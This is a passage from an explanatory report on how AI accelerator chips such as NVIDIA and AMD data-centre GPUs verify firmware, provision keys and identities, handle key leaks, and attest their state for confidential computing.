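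The double check also protects against some attacks that would defeat a single check. A thief or a dishonest repairer could remove the external chip or connect wires to the flash memory, since both are exposed on the board, but the FSP's boot ROM is inside the GPU and would still reject altered firmware. If researchers found a flaw in the FSP's boot ROM, NVIDIA could not repair it in chips already sold, but the external chip might still keep altered firmware from reaching the FSP. The two checks are less independent if both accept signatures made with the same NVIDIA key, because a thief with that key could pass both. NVIDIA's public descriptions don't specify whether they do.

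The sources disagree about which of the two is the root of trust. The kernel documentation and NVIDIA's white paper call the processor inside the GPU the root of trust. The engineer considers the external chip "more fundamental" because it starts first and then starts everything else, but says only some boards have one. On a board without one, the FSP's boot ROM is the only root of trust.

### Settings that change without new firmware

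Even when every signature is valid, a GPU can behave very differently depending on its settings. The FSP gives access to these through a system that NVIDIA calls Product Reconfiguration Control, in which each setting, or "knob", has a number. The Linux kernel documentation lists knobs for memory error correction, links between GPUs, sharing one GPU among several virtual machines, and confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's code and data from the server's operator, among other examples.

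Each knob has an active value, which applies now, and a persistent value, which is held in a small permanent memory on the board and takes effect at a later start. The nova-core driver reads the virtual-machine setting (number 0x29) before it loads any firmware, because its value affects how the driver should set up the GPU.

Administrators can change settings too. In May 2026, NVIDIA's administration tools gained a command for writing knobs directly, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* page for the tools. The same release stopped the tools from changing certain Hopper-only knobs on Blackwell GPUs. It also made them reject attempts to turn on confidential computing on the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPU, probably because confidential computing also depends on the CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur list AMD and Intel processors with particular isolation features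 as a requirement.

A change to confidential-computing mode takes effect only after a GPU reset, which erases the memory and the encryption keys. Otherwise, an administrator could turn the protection off while a customer's model was in memory and read the model.

At the next start in confidential mode, the GPU blocks most of the host's usual routes to it. Gu and colleagues measured part of this on an H100. They read the entire 16-megabyte address range through which the host reaches the GPU's control registers, which took about 4.2 million reads of four bytes each. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and about 80% returned an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 fields still returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA has not published what those fields contain. Some presumably let operators manage the GPU, but Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA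 to explain what the fields do and why they must stay readable.

NVIDIA also offers a developer version of confidential mode, in which encryption stays on but programmers can read the GPU's performance counters. Normal confidential mode disables the counters because an observer could use them to work out what a customer's program is doing.

These modes can all use the same firmware, so secure boot does not show which one is active. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker who controls the host can change the settings freely. A customer who depends on confidential mode therefore needs the GPU itself to provide an attestation report that covers both its settings and its firmware.

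### What SEC2 does in each generation

Public accounts of SEC2's role in start-up seem to contradict each other. According to the kernel documentation on Hopper and Blackwell, there is "no SEC2 involvement". The NVIDIA engineer gives the order on the H100 as external root, FSP, GSP and then SEC2. Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that starts the GSP through SEC2, beginning with Blackwell.

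Most of the conflict disappears when each chip generation and mode is considered separately. The kernel documentation describes the steps up to the start of GSP-RM, and on Hopper, SEC2 plays no part in them. SEC2 starts afterwards, which matches the order the engineer gave. Gu and colleagues inferred from NVIDIA's patents and the driver's behaviour that, in confidential mode, SEC2 then decrypts or verifies certain data arriving from the CPU, checks that nobody has altered the commands sent to it, and erases memory that a customer no longer needs.

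| Generation and mode | What starts GSP-RM | SEC2's role |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Booter, running on SEC2 | Checks and starts GSP-RM |
| Hopper, ordinary mode | FSP, through GSP-FMC | Starts after the GSP |
| Hopper, confidential mode | FSP, through GSP-FMC | Starts after the GSP, then protects data and commands |
| Blackwell, nova-core driver | FSP, through GSP-FMC | None in starting GSP-RM |
| Blackwell, NVIDIA's driver | FSP, with a second path through SEC2 | Can start the GSP on the second path |

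The two drivers differ on Blackwell. In Courbot's list, every Blackwell chip that nova-core supports uses the FSP method. Gu and colleagues write only that the GSP "can also" start through SEC2, so the SEC2 path may be for particular products or for later use. They did their experiments on an H100 and inferred the Blackwell path from the driver's code.

Sources also disagree about which processor turns on confidential mode and produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing both, while a 2023 NVIDIA talk described the FSP doing both. According to the forum answer, which is more specific about the report, the GSP signs it in a section of its software reserved for attestation. RISC-V International, which maintains the processor design that NVIDIA uses for these controllers, describes how NVIDIA's software divides a controller into partitions that run independently. The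 forum answer is probably the best guide to the H100, since patents are written to cover many possible designs. No comparably direct source identifies the processor that turns on confidential mode.

Gu and colleagues argue that the answer makes no difference to security, because a customer has to trust both SEC2 and the FSP anyway. This is true for customers, but the answer matters to a researcher looking for flaws because it determines which firmware to examine.

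### AMD's Instinct accelerators

AMD's Instinct data-centre GPUs also have an on-chip security processor, called the Platform Security Processor (PSP). According to the documentation for AMD's open-source Linux driver, amdgpu, the PSP enforces security policy and validates and loads firmware for the other parts of the GPU.

The driver's code for the MI300 series shows the order of events from the host's side. The driver first checks whether the PSP's operating system is already running. If it isn't, the driver waits for the PSP's boot loader to signal that it is ready. It then copies one piece of firmware at a time into a memory buffer and gives the boot loader the address and a command to load it. The pieces can include a database of keys and a table of minimum security versions, which protects against rollback. The last piece is the PSP's operating system, and once it is running, the driver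 sends it the firmware for the GPU's other processors.

As in NVIDIA's newer design, the host delivers the firmware and a processor inside the GPU accepts or rejects it. But while NVIDIA's FSP checks one small loader, which then checks the main control firmware, AMD's PSP goes on to check firmware for many parts of the chip itself. More of the chip's security therefore depends on the PSP's operating system, which is a larger program than a boot ROM.

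As with the public key in NVIDIA's message, the boot loader needs something already on the chip to tell AMD's key database from a forged one. The driver's code can't show what that is, because the check happens inside the PSP. It also can't show whether a separate chip on the board guards the flash memory, because such a chip would finish its work before the driver loads.

### What outsiders cannot see

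Most of what the public knows about these sequences comes from drivers, whose code shows what the host sends to the GPU and what comes back, but not what the GPU does in between. Gu and colleagues added recording code to the open parts of NVIDIA's software, intercepted calls to the closed parts, and compared the results with patents and talks. They could not observe the GPU's own firmware running, and they describe the order in which the GSP and SEC2 start as "opaque" because the hand-over takes place inside the chip.

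NVIDIA has not published the FSP's boot ROM or firmware source code, and it keeps the meaning of most control registers secret. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the most important points: that the FSP compares the hashes correctly, protects its copy of the loader from the host, and accepts only NVIDIA's key.

Experiments can fill some of the gaps. An owner could change one byte of the loader and see whether the FSP returns an error. An error would show that the FSP rejects that particular file, but the test would not reveal a second key that the FSP also accepts, or a file specially built to make the check malfunction. The owner would be unlikely to find either without the boot ROM and firmware code.

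## How are keys and identities put into a chip and managed?

A chip leaves the foundry with blank fuses, so it has no record of whose firmware to accept and no secret it can use to prove its identity. Provisioning supplies both, often at a contractor's site, and mistakes made there can stay in the fuses for the life of the chip.

Makers of AI accelerators publish little about how they put keys and identities into their chips and manage them. The fullest public accounts come from two open designs for roots of trust, Caliptra and OpenTitan. Caliptra is relevant because AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to its specification. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* is useful because it assumes that neither the foundry nor the contractor that packages and tests the chips will keep a secret. NVIDIA's procedure for its GPUs may differ from both.

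### Life-cycle states

A chip's life-cycle state is a value in its fuses that determines which debugging ports work and which other fuses the factory may write. A chip can only move forward through the states, because nobody can reset a burnt fuse. These are the main ones in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*:

| State | Purpose | What the debugging port reaches |
|---|---|---|
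| Raw | Blank chip | Only the circuit that changes the state |
| TestUnlocked | Electrical testing | The whole chip |
| TestLocked | Closing a chip between tests | Only the state circuit |
| Manuf | Writing secrets and key hashes | The state circuit, plus a chip-level port if the maker allows it |
| Prod | Normal use | Only the state circuit, unless a signed request opens more |
| RMA | Examining a returned chip | The whole chip |
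| Scrap | Disposal | Only the state circuit |

The test machine moves a raw chip into TestUnlocked by sending it a token, which works like a password. Designers build this first token into the circuits, so every chip of the same design shares it, and a technician at the test site could learn it. The technician would gain little, because a raw chip contains no secrets yet, but a stolen sample could still help an attacker study the design. OpenTitan's boot ROM therefore enforces secure boot from the start, so that even an unfinished chip runs only signed software.

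During testing, the machine writes the tokens that will authorise the chip's later state changes, and a dishonest technician could copy them. OpenTitan lets the maker give each chip different tokens, so a copied token works on only one chip. Test tokens also stop working once the chip leaves the test states. The token for the RMA state is more dangerous because it still works after the chip is sold. The main protection in that case is that Caliptra clears its secrets before the debugging port opens.

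An attacker has almost no chance of guessing a token, because tokens are 128 bits long and OpenTitan allows a combined total of 24 state changes and attempts over the chip's life. The chip adds one to the count before it checks the token, so an attacker can't keep a wrong guess from being counted by cutting the power after the check.

Wafers often move between sites during testing. The first site can put the chips into the TestLocked state, which closes the debugging port until the next site sends the right token. Someone who steals the chips in transit can't use the port to examine them or load software.

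### Creating the device secret

Each chip needs a unique secret number because all its later keys come from it. In Caliptra, this number is 512 bits long. A maker can create it in three ways.

The factory can generate the secret number outside the chip and inject it. This is the riskiest method at a contract site, since a technician who controls the test machine could record each secret during injection or give several chips the same one. OpenTitan addresses this with a protocol in which the test machine only relays data between the chip and a server. The server has a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them without releasing them. The chip creates a temporary key pair and sends out the public key with an authentication tag. The server checks the tag, then generates the secrets and encrypts them so that only that chip, and not the technician,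 can read them.

The tag depends on a key that only genuine chips and the server should be able to compute. OpenTitan assumes that the foundry, which knows the chip's circuits, doesn't help the test contractor forge the tag. If the two worked together, they might be able to pass off a program on a laptop as a chip and collect the secrets meant for a real one.

In the second method, the chip generates its own secret. In Caliptra, the test machine sets a request bit. At the next power-up, the boot ROM confirms that the chip is in the manufacturing state, takes 512 bits from the on-chip random number generator and passes them to the fuse controller, which burns them into fuses. The secret never has to leave the chip. The maker has to test the generator's output before relying on it, because a poor generator is then an insider's best chance of learning the secret. If the generator produced only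 a million different values, anyone who knew about the flaw could try them all.

The third method uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny, uncontrollable differences between chips. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells in a given chip settle the same way every time. The chip turns this pattern into a secret whenever it starts, so there is no stored secret to read while the power is off. A few cells change with temperature and age, so the factory records correction data at the first reading, which lets the chip recover the same secret later. An insider could try to read the pattern during that first reading, and the maker has to disable that access afterwards.

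A secret stored in fuses must be protected from attackers with microscopes as well as from technicians. According to CHIPS Alliance (2024), Caliptra stores the secret in scrambled form and unscrambles it in hardware at each cold start. But the scrambling key is part of the circuit design, so it is the same in every chip of that design. According to the specification, a determined attacker is likely to extract the key by destroying one chip, and makers should treat such shared keys as worthless within "a number of quarters". After that, the secret's safety depends on how hard the fuses are to read.

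### Burning key hashes and issuing a certificate

While the chip is in the manufacturing state, the test machine also burns in the hash of the maker's public keys. If an insider replaced this hash with the hash of another key, the chip would reject the maker's firmware and probably fail its final test. A subtler attack is to add a second hash, so that the chip accepts firmware from both the maker and the attacker. Caliptra's reference layout has room for sixteen vendor hashes, so an insider might write the maker's hash in the first slot and the attacker's in a spare slot.

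The factory can guard against this by reading back every slot, including the empty ones, and then locking that group of fuses. Caliptra adds a check that works after the chip leaves the factory. At each start, its boot ROM includes the hash of the vendor's keys in the measurements it certifies, so a buyer can detect a chip that is using a false hash.

The chip now needs a certificate to show that its identity key belongs to a genuine product. It derives the identity key pair from the device secret, keeps the private key and sends the public key in a certificate request. The HSM on the factory floor checks the request and signs the certificate with the maker's key.

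An insider could replace the chip's request with one containing the insider's own public key. The HSM would then certify a key that existed only on the insider's computer, and that computer could pose as a genuine accelerator for years. CHIPS Alliance admits that version 1.0 of Caliptra did not fully prevent this on its own. In version 2.0, the chip attaches an authentication code to the request, and the HSM verifies it before signing. An insider could also ask the HSM for extra certificates. OpenTitan sends the factory's server a list of expected device numbers and records finished certificates in an online registry, so the maker should be able to find any extras by comparing the two.

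Finally, the test machine moves the chip into the production state and debugging closes. A careless or bribed technician could skip this step and ship a chip that anyone with a debugging cable could take over. Caliptra makes that visible too, because the certificate its boot ROM issues at start-up carries a warning flag if the chip is still in the manufacturing state or its debugging port is open. To debug a production chip, an engineer must present a request signed with an authorised key. The maker can define up to eight levels of access, each with its own key.

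Both designs depend on an HSM that works properly and a server that sends it only data that should be signed. The Caliptra specification treats the factory's operational security as out of scope.

### Deriving a new secret from the firmware

A key derived from the device secret alone would be the same whatever firmware the chip was running. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, makes the chip's keys depend on its firmware as well. At start-up the chip computes

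CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(*first mutable code*))

UDS is the unique device secret, H is a hash function, and the first mutable code is the earliest start-up code that the maker can still change. HMAC is a standard way of combining a secret with other data. Anyone who knows both can compute the result, but the result doesn't reveal the secret. The output is called the "compound device identifier" (CDI), which is misleading because it is a secret.

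In Caliptra, the sequence goes roughly as follows:

1. The hardware recovers the device secret, uses it to derive the first keys and erases it until the next cold start.
2. The boot ROM hashes the first mutable code and combines the hash with a secret derived in step 1.
3. From the result, the ROM derives a key pair and issues a certificate for it that lists the hash.
4. The ROM starts the first mutable code and gives it the new secret and key pair.
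5. That code does the same for the main firmware, passing on a newer secret and withholding its own.

Caliptra also uses the chip's life-cycle state and whether debugging is enabled to derive keys, so a chip in debug mode gets different keys even if its firmware is unchanged. The whole process, including start-up, takes less than 200 milliseconds.

As a toy example, suppose the chip doesn't use HMAC but multiplies the secret by the hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. If the device secret is 57 and the hash of the first code is 23, then 57 × 23 = 1,311, which leaves a remainder of 99. If the hash of the main firmware is 41, then 99 × 41 = 4,059, which leaves a remainder of 19 as the next secret.

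| Case | Device secret | Hash of first code | First new secret | Hash of main firmware | Second new secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original firmware | 57 | 23 | 99 | 41 | 19 |
| Altered first code | 57 | 24 | 55 | 41 | 33 |
| Another chip, original firmware | 58 | 23 | 21 | 41 | 53 |

When an attacker alters the first code, both new secrets change, even though the main firmware is the same. The altered code receives 55 instead of the 99 it would need to pass as the original. It can't compute 99 without the device secret, which the hardware has already erased. (With this toy function, an attacker could work backwards from 55 and 24 to reach 57, but HMAC prevents that.) The altered chip therefore can't sign with the original key. It does receive a certificate for its new key, but that certificate lists the altered hash, which an outsider can check in an attestation report.

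A legitimate update also changes the keys, which is useful after a break-in. Suppose a bug in the main firmware let an attacker steal the secret 19. The maker fixes the bug, the hash becomes 42, and the chip derives a new secret, the remainder of 99 × 42, which is 17. An attacker who has only 19 can't compute 17, so the patched chip has an identity the attacker doesn't share, and nobody has to replace the hardware. If the attacker had stolen 99, the maker would have to change the first code too.

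However, an update makes data encrypted with the old secret unreadable unless the owner prepares for it. Caliptra can predict the key that certain updates will produce, so the owner can protect the data with the new key before restarting. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies some other practical details that the Trusted Computing Group's specification leaves open, such as the size of the device secret.

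### A second secret from the buyer

DICE can't recover from the theft of the device secret itself. Someone who copied it at the test site could compute every later key and impersonate the chip in the buyer's data centre. Caliptra gives buyers a partial defence called field entropy, 32 bytes of fuses that the buyer fills after delivery. The chip should mix a number supplied by the buyer with a random number it generates, then burn the result into the fuses. After the next reset, it derives a local identity from both the factory secret and the new one, which the thief doesn't have.

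The buyer has to register this local identity. That is the thief's best chance, because the chip uses its factory identity to certify the local one, and the thief can use the factory identity too. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the factory certificate alone during registration, and to register the identity in a protected environment where nobody can intercept the exchange. After that, the owner should accept only the registered identity. Field entropy does not protect against a thief who reads the fuses later, for example during a repair.

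### Who holds the signing keys

A thief who steals a firmware signing key can sign firmware for every chip that accepts that key, whereas a stolen device secret only lets them impersonate one chip. Vendors are supposed to keep signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), where staff can request signatures but can't copy the key. Intel said in *Chips & Salsa Episode 59* that it does this for its production keys and knew of no leaks of them.

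An HSM can't detect whether firmware is malicious, so an intruder who takes over the computer that submits files for signing can get malicious firmware signed without obtaining the key. Vendors can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve each release and by keeping development keys separate from production keys. But signing tools don't always help protect the key. Binarly, a firmware-security company that has investigated many of the known leaks, found in *Dissecting Intel’s Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) that most of the signing tools for Intel's firmware protections are designed to read the private key from an ordinary file.

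Vendors must also decide how many keys to use. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) counted the keys controlling secure boot in firmware images from 2021 to 2024. Lenovo used 154 keys and Acer used six. A company with six keys can guard each one more closely, but the leak of one affects far more machines.

Caliptra can also require two signatures on firmware, one from the vendor and one from the machine's owner. If the owner's key hash is in the fuses, the chip refuses firmware that lacks either signature. A thief with the vendor's key would then also need the owner's. Large cloud companies could manage this, but a small company with one rack of servers might worry about losing a second signing key.

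### Updates and rollback protection

For rollback protection, Caliptra compares a security version number in the signed part of each firmware file with the minimum stored in its fuses. Suppose the minimum is 5 and the vendor fixes a serious flaw in release 6. The owner installs release 6, checks that it works and then burns one more fuse to raise the minimum to 6. From then on, the chip refuses release 5.

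Until the owner raises the minimum, an attacker can go back to the flawed release. Once it is raised, the owner can't go back either, even if the new release crashes under heavy load. Vendors therefore raise the number only for security fixes that justify it. Caliptra's counters must support at least 64 steps, and CHIPS Alliance expects makers to use them sparingly.

The maker can also turn off rollback protection by burning a fuse, which suits servers where a separate chip provides that protection. A dishonest test technician could burn the same fuse to leave a chip open to old firmware. Caliptra records the fuse's state in its start-up measurements, so a buyer can check them to see whether the protection is off.

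NVIDIA restricts rollback to older firmware on some of its AI hardware. HGX is its platform for servers with several linked GPUs, and Secure AI is its name for confidential computing on them. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. NVIDIA doesn't explain why or say whether fuses enforce the limit. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes a similar restriction on retimers, small chips that clean up signals on the links between components. Once an operator installs firmware bundle 26.07.2 on a DGX H100 server, attempts to return the retimers to an earlier bundle fail. NVIDIA lists this as a known issue, so it may be a side effect rather than a security measure.

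Some updates take effect without a restart, so two chips running the same firmware may have run different versions since they last started. Suppose version B has a flaw, and one chip goes from A to B to C while another goes straight from A to C. An attacker may have used B to tamper with data that the first chip still holds in memory. Caliptra keeps one register for the current version and another that covers every version since the last cold start, so an owner can tell the two chips apart.

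### Revoking a key

If a signing key leaks, the chip must stop accepting it. This would be impossible if the fused hash covered only one key, so Caliptra's hash covers a list of keys, including up to four conventional ones. Caliptra has separate keys for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Each key has a revocation fuse. After a leak, the vendor signs new firmware with the next key on the list, owners install it, and each chip then burns the fuse for the leaked key.

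If a chip burned the fuse that revokes a stolen key before installing firmware signed with a new one, it would reject its own firmware at the next start. Each chip also has to receive the change individually, so one sitting in a warehouse will keep accepting the stolen key. The command to burn these fuses needs protection too, because an attacker who could send it freely might revoke good keys and leave the chip unable to start. CHIPS Alliance requires makers to authorise such commands but lets them choose the method.

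Revoking a device's certificate is easier, since nothing in the chip has to change. The maker adds the certificate to a public list of revoked ones, but this works only if owners check the list before they accept a chip. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* expects owners who issue their own certificates to keep a register linking each one to the maker's certificate, so they can act when the maker revokes its certificate.

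### Repair, resale and disposal

To diagnose a returned chip, the maker may need the same deep access that the factory had. A signed debug request temporarily opens a production chip for debugging. Caliptra clears its keys before opening the debug port, and the chip needs a full restart before it can use them again. If this access isn't enough, the maker can move the chip into the RMA (return merchandise authorisation) state, which CHIPS Alliance treats as the end of the chip's useful life. The chip doesn't go back to the customer as a working part, so a repair shop can't open it completely, tamper with it and return it to service.

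A change of owner, unlike a change of life-cycle state, has to be reversible, so OpenTitan stores ownership in rewritable flash memory rather than fuses. The new owner first gets the chip's identity and the maker's certificate. The chip then accepts the new owner's firmware keys and generates a new owner identity. The new owner checks this identity against the maker's certificate and sends the chip any further secrets in encrypted form. The previous owner's firmware keys no longer control what the chip runs.

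Caliptra chips can also be resold, but earlier owners may have filled all of a chip's field-entropy slots. The chip would still work, but the buyer would have to depend on secrets that existed before the purchase, which an earlier owner or repairer may have had a chance to steal.

When disposing of a chip, the owner has to destroy the secrets stored in its write-once fuses. A blank fuse reads 0 and a burnt one reads 1, so the chip burns every remaining 0. For example, 0110 becomes 1111, and the original value is lost. Caliptra does this in the Scrap state, which a chip can enter from any other state without a token. This lets an owner who has lost the tokens still erase the secrets, but it could also let an attacker destroy working hardware. Under the specification, makers of certified products should restrict who can trigger the erasure.

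### Test keys in finished products

The known failures of key management have mostly involved servers and personal computers. They matter for AI because AI accelerators depend on a host CPU and a BMC that use the same kinds of keys.

Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) concerns the Platform Key, which controls UEFI Secure Boot, the check that a computer's boot firmware makes before it starts an operating system. American Megatrends International (AMI), a supplier of boot firmware, provided a test version of this key with its sample code. Equipment makers were supposed to replace it, but many didn't, even though its name included the words "DO NOT TRUST". Matrosov and Pagani estimate that around 10% of firmware is affected.

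The private half of one test key had also leaked. Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) reports that it was in a public code repository, encrypted with a four-character password. A standard keyboard allows about 81 million such passwords, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in under a minute and a half.

An attacker who holds this key and controls an affected machine can authorise a new key for updating Secure Boot's lists of allowed and forbidden programs, then add malicious start-up software to the allowed list. Owners can replace a Platform Key because it is in rewritable memory, and vendors issued fixes for many products. Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025, but older machines may still have the flaw. Intel's *PKFail* (2024) said that the Intel products on Binarly's list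 were no longer supported and would get no updates.

Binarly then found that a key with a similar label, "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST", had signed the BMC's boot loader on some Supermicro servers. Nobody has shown that the private key leaked, and Supermicro replied that it gives the test key the same protection as its production keys. Matrosov and Pagani doubt this, partly because the production certificates have shorter lifetimes and appear to come from an HSM. The latest firmware they checked in 2025 still used the test key.

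### The leaked Boot Guard keys

Intel Boot Guard checks a computer's boot firmware before the CPU runs it. The computer's manufacturer burns the hash of a public key into fuses in Intel's chipset. The matching private key signs a short file, the Key Manifest, which contains the hash of a second public key. The second private key signs the Boot Policy Manifest, which contains the hash of the first block of boot firmware.

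In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, and later released 1.5 terabytes of its data. The files contained both types of Boot Guard private key. Binarly (2023) estimated that 166 MSI products accept these keys, but its estimate two years later was 116 (Matrosov and Pagani). The files also contained 27 keys for signing firmware updates, which affected 57 products.

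An attacker with the Boot Guard keys can make altered boot firmware that an affected machine accepts, but still has to write it to the machine's flash memory. Binarly explains that an attacker who also has the update keys and administrator rights could package the altered firmware as an ordinary update and install it from the operating system. Other researchers used the leaked Boot Guard keys to sign a modified image and installed it on an MSI device.

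Intel objected to reports that its own keys had leaked. It said the Intel keys in the leaks were test or pre-production keys, which it had given to equipment makers for development, and that some had ended up in finished products. Binarly accepted that sample keys were part of the cause but criticised the lack of checks on products before sale. Intel's explanation establishes who made the mistake, but affected machines are no safer because they can't distinguish a test key from a production key.

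Boot Guard keys leaked both before and after the MSI leak. In 2022 someone published firmware files for Intel-based computers, including five Boot Guard private keys that affected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025 Binarly found two more keys in an update package for computers made by Clevo, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and matched them to 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. CERT/CC warned about the Clevo leak that October in *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). Firmware released in 2025 still used keys from the earlier leaks, because manufacturers can't easily change a hash once they have burned it into fuses. No comparable leak from 2026 is widely known, and no leak of a firmware signing key for an AI accelerator has been publicly confirmed.

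### The certificates stolen from NVIDIA

In February 2022 the extortion group LAPSUS$ said it had taken a terabyte of data from NVIDIA, including firmware and "everything about Falcon", the small processors that check firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA confirmed only the theft of passwords and proprietary information. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), the group published two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018.

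Criminals could use the certificates and their private keys to sign Windows programs and drivers in NVIDIA's name. Drivers run with the operating system's highest privileges, so a malicious one can switch off security software. Within days, researchers found password-stealing and remote-control tools that carried NVIDIA's signature. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them in some circumstances because Microsoft had kept exceptions for older drivers, including those signed with certificates issued before late July 2015.

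These keys served a different purpose from the ones that protect a GPU's firmware:

| Keys | What a holder could sign | What a holder could not sign |
|---|---|---|
| AMI test Platform Key | Changes to the keys that control Secure Boot's program lists | Boot firmware |
| MSI Boot Guard keys | The manifests that approve boot firmware on affected models | Boot firmware for machines with a different hash in their fuses, or Intel microcode |
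| MSI update keys | Firmware update packages for affected models | The manifests that Boot Guard checks |
| NVIDIA Windows certificates | Windows programs and, where Windows allowed it, drivers | GPU firmware, unless NVIDIA used the same keys for both |

Nothing public suggests that NVIDIA used the same keys for both, or that LAPSUS$ obtained the keys for GPU firmware. If the group took the firmware's source code, an attacker could use it to look for flaws, but not to produce a valid signature.

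In March 2026, Microsoft announced that current versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 would stop trusting drivers from the old signing programme by default, starting with the April update. It kept a list of exceptions for reputable drivers still widely used.

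## How can an outsider tell what firmware a chip is running?

Software on a server can list the firmware versions of its GPUs, but anyone who controls the host can make it display any version. A customer who rents the server needs evidence that the host can't forge. In attestation, the chip itself signs a report on its firmware and settings. Gu and colleagues point out that secure boot is no substitute, because it can't guarantee that the vendor hasn't revoked the firmware since signing it.

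### The exchange

The party that checks the report is the verifier. It can be a program inside the rented machine or an online service. The exchange that Gu and colleagues traced on an H100 goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and link the key that signs reports to the device's identity key. The other three come from the driver and link the identity key to NVIDIA's root certificate.
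2. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with false certificates beneath it. It then checks the signatures and contacts an NVIDIA service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The GPU returns a signed report. This contains the nonce, 64 measurement records, and data that identify the driver and the VBIOS.
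5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and VBIOS and compares them with the measurements.
6. If everything agrees, the customer can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and start work.

The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old report. Suppose a server's operator records a good report on Monday and loads firmware with a known flaw on Tuesday. Monday's report still has a valid signature and the right measurements, but it contains Monday's nonce, and the operator can't insert Tuesday's without invalidating the signature. The GPU also derives its report-signing key partly from its firmware measurements, much as in DICE.

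The messages follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, so a verifier can use the same basic messages for components from different makers. SPDM specifies how one component requests another's certificates and measurements, and how the two agree on encryption keys. It doesn't specify which measurements are acceptable. In NVIDIA's design, the driver makes the requests and the GPU system processor (GSP) answers them. The two also agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys on an H100 to protect different kinds of traffic.

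### What a failed check would mean

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. Each file lists the expected hashes for one release. The verifier needs one file for the driver and another for the VBIOS, because NVIDIA releases them separately.

The result is a list of claims, most of them true or false. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines more than thirty, but the main ones come down to eight checks:

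| Check | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|
| The report contains the right nonce | Someone reused an old report or one made for another verifier |
| The device's certificates lead to NVIDIA and are still valid | The chip is not a genuine NVIDIA GPU, or NVIDIA has revoked its identity |
| The revocation answer is signed and fresh | Someone reused a "good" answer from before a revocation |
| The report's signature is valid | Someone altered the report or signed it with another key |
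| The firmware identity in the certificate matches the report | The certificate belongs to a different firmware state |
| The reference files have valid signatures and the right versions | Someone supplied a forged file or one for another release |
| The measurements match the reference values | The firmware or settings differ from those that NVIDIA expects |
| Secure boot is on and debugging is off | The GPU might run unsigned code, or someone might inspect it through the debug facilities |

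A measurement mismatch is the hardest failure to interpret, because a genuine GPU can cause one. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by burning fuses that permanently turn off the bad channels. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. NVIDIA warned that repaired GPUs could fail attestation with certain driver versions, and said this was not a security vulnerability. An operator who had not seen the notice would have struggled to tell a repair from tampering.

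A GPU can pass every check while running outdated firmware, because the verifier compares it against the reference file for whatever version the GPU reports. A customer who wants to exclude a release with a known flaw has to check the version numbers too, or rely on NVIDIA to revoke the certificate for that release's reference file.

Expiry dates can also affect the result. In a sample from Intel (2026) for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the certificates for the reference files expire in late 2027. The device's own certificates expire on the last day of 9999, so in practice NVIDIA can withdraw a GPU's identity only by revoking it.

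### Confidential computing on a GPU

Attestation matters most to customers who rely on confidential computing to hide their work from the machine's operator. The protection starts on the host CPU. Cloud companies usually divide a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and are controlled by a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read all of a virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to encrypt that memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.

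A GPU needs a different arrangement because its processors have to work on unencrypted data. NVIDIA sets aside a protected region of the GPU's memory, which can be around 90% of the total, and uses hardware firewalls to block the host from reading it. Software in the confidential virtual machine encrypts data and puts it in an ordinary memory buffer, which the host can see. The GPU copies the encrypted data from the buffer, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return the same way.

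NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the data in the GPU's own memory. That memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to cut the package open to reach the connections between them. Gu and colleagues note that this would probably destroy the chip, and NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its security guarantees.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says Blackwell's confidential mode encrypts these links. Protected PCIe, a multi-GPU mode on Hopper, does not. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that an attacker with physical access could read the unencrypted traffic, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain.

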